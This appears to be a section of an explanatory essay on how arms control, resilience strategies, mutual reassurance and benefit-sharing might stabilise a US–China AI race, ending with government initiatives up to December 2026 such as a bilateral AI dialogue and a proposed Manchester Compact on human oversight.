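Some agreements could make a first strike less effective without stopping the race. Altmann recommended preventive arms control, which means banning or limiting weapons before armies come to depend on them. He wanted to ban space weapons, scattered sensors smaller than a few centimetres and, with very few exceptions, mobile devices smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. Ideally he would ban armed autonomous systems too. Failing that, he wanted a human to make the decision to fire.

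These rules would apply to many of the weapons in Gubrud's scenarios. Without tiny sensors and robots, a state would find it harder to locate and disable a rival's missiles in secret. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make it difficult to strike thousands of targets at once. Gubrud's own priority was a treaty to ban testing or placing destructive devices in orbit and targeting satellites from the ground.

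But the small devices worth banning are also easy to hide. Altmann accepted that, in the long term, preventing misuse would require "very intense inspection rights" and international criminal law. The chance to restrict drones early has largely passed. Some of those used in Ukraine are close to his size limit, and neither side is likely to give them up during the war. Limits on space weapons look more promising, because other countries can track satellites, although they can't always tell what a satellite is for.

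Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A rival would then gain less by attacking that industry, and the United States would have less reason to panic if it fell behind for a while. The strategy doesn't depend on an agreement. Frelinger and Mueller assume that the race will continue, and they don't aim to win it or slow it down. They drew on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

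In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says this sort of protection includes hiding and strengthening facilities, defending them against missiles and hackers, and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Most of the cost comes at the start, and tighter security can slow research. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected.

Attacks that take few resources are especially hard to discourage. If success is worth 50 times the resources a cyberattack takes, the attack is worth trying at any chance of success above 2%. Threats of retaliation could make attacking less worthwhile, but only if the victim can identify the attacker. Even then, retaliating in kind may not be enough, because a state that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess.

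The bigger problem with Rideout is that it makes the leader's project harder to stop, so a rival that expects the project to produce a decisive advantage might attack before the defences are finished. Supporters of MAIM oppose heavy protection for this reason. Rideout also offers little protection if the advantage is decisive, since the rival's forces could overcome whatever defences the United States had built. It works best if AI brings large but temporary advantages.

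### Reassuring a rival

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, would add promises to this protection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new abilities, so that others would not expect it to subjugate them.

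Mazarr combines these promises with better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes protecting electric grids, hospitals and other services as well as AI companies. The plan is meant to reduce distrust, the gain from striking first, and the fear of suddenly losing power to a rival.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even a great scientific discovery would need testing and manufacturing before it changed the balance of power. If he is right, no country will suddenly become able to dominate the rest, so rivals will have no obvious last chance to attack.

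Mazarr admits that crossing one profound threshold could change this. AI's success against the UK government's hardest test network showed that some abilities arrive suddenly. That was progress in one field, as Mazarr would expect, but a similar jump in the ability to find missile launchers might be enough to frighten a nuclear power.

He also admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem alone. A promise not to attack AI projects doesn't cover what the winner will do afterwards, so it doesn't address the commitment problem. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that governments believe actions over words. Racing hard makes a state less reassuring, but slowing down may earn it little trust.

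Resilience can also make reassurance harder. Mueller mentions that the United States could show it doesn't seek dominance by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and defend it. Protecting the infrastructure would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it would also take away one of China's means of stopping the United States if American promises not to seek dominance turned out to be false.

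### Sharing the benefits

Drexler made a case for racing in his 1986 book but later emphasized cooperation. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, cooperating would be a safer way to become better off than fighting over them.

Large growth in resources could leave a country with relatively little to gain from seizing a rival's share. Suppose two countries share the world's resources equally, and each doubling of a country's wealth is worth about as much to it as the one before. If resources grow a thousandfold and the countries keep sharing them equally, each gains about ten doublings. Seizing the other's half would add only one more, and a country that tried might lose everything.

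Governments also want things that growth can't multiply, such as status, control of Taiwan and military superiority over their rivals. A thousandfold increase in resources could pay for a thousandfold increase in weapons. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could take the other's half of the resources at little risk to itself. Drexler's case for cooperation is therefore strongest when neither side expects to win easily. In *AI Prospects*, he argues that cooperation offers more security than a bet on winning because nobody knows how AI or its military uses will develop.

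Drexler doesn't expect goodwill to be enough. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he suggests that states should use pressure to overcome obstacles to deals that benefit both sides, not to extract concessions. The country under pressure may find it hard to tell the difference.

In RAND's race game, sharing the benefits means raising B, the value of coming second. China may already value second place fairly highly. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learn, and then put the technology to better use. If so, an attack would destroy something that China hoped to exploit. The United States could encourage this by allowing more technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, although that would also help China build stronger AI. The tighter American export controls of 2026 may preserve the American lead, but they also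 give China more reason to fear being shut out.

### What had governments done by December 2026?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.) The channel could reduce the temptation to strike first in a crisis. For instance, if an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese computers, Chinese officials could ask for an explanation before retaliating. The dialogue might reduce distrust if it continues long enough, but talking does not limit either country's AI.

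President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

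Such a rule would mainly address the danger of machines starting or escalating a war before anyone could stop them. Without a written text, though, each government can decide what counts as human involvement. One might require an officer to approve every target, while the other might let a single officer approve ten thousand at once. Even a strict rule would not remove the fear of a disarming strike, because a president could order one personally.

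Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

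Disclosure and independent checks could make a rival's progress and intentions easier to judge. But they would have to reveal something about the most advanced models, where security and transparency conflict most. The Compact's section on beneficial use might ease the fear of being shut out if it gave other countries real access to the technology. But none of the Compact's four subjects limits how powerful a country's AI may become, so even a successful Compact might leave the expected shift in power as large as before.
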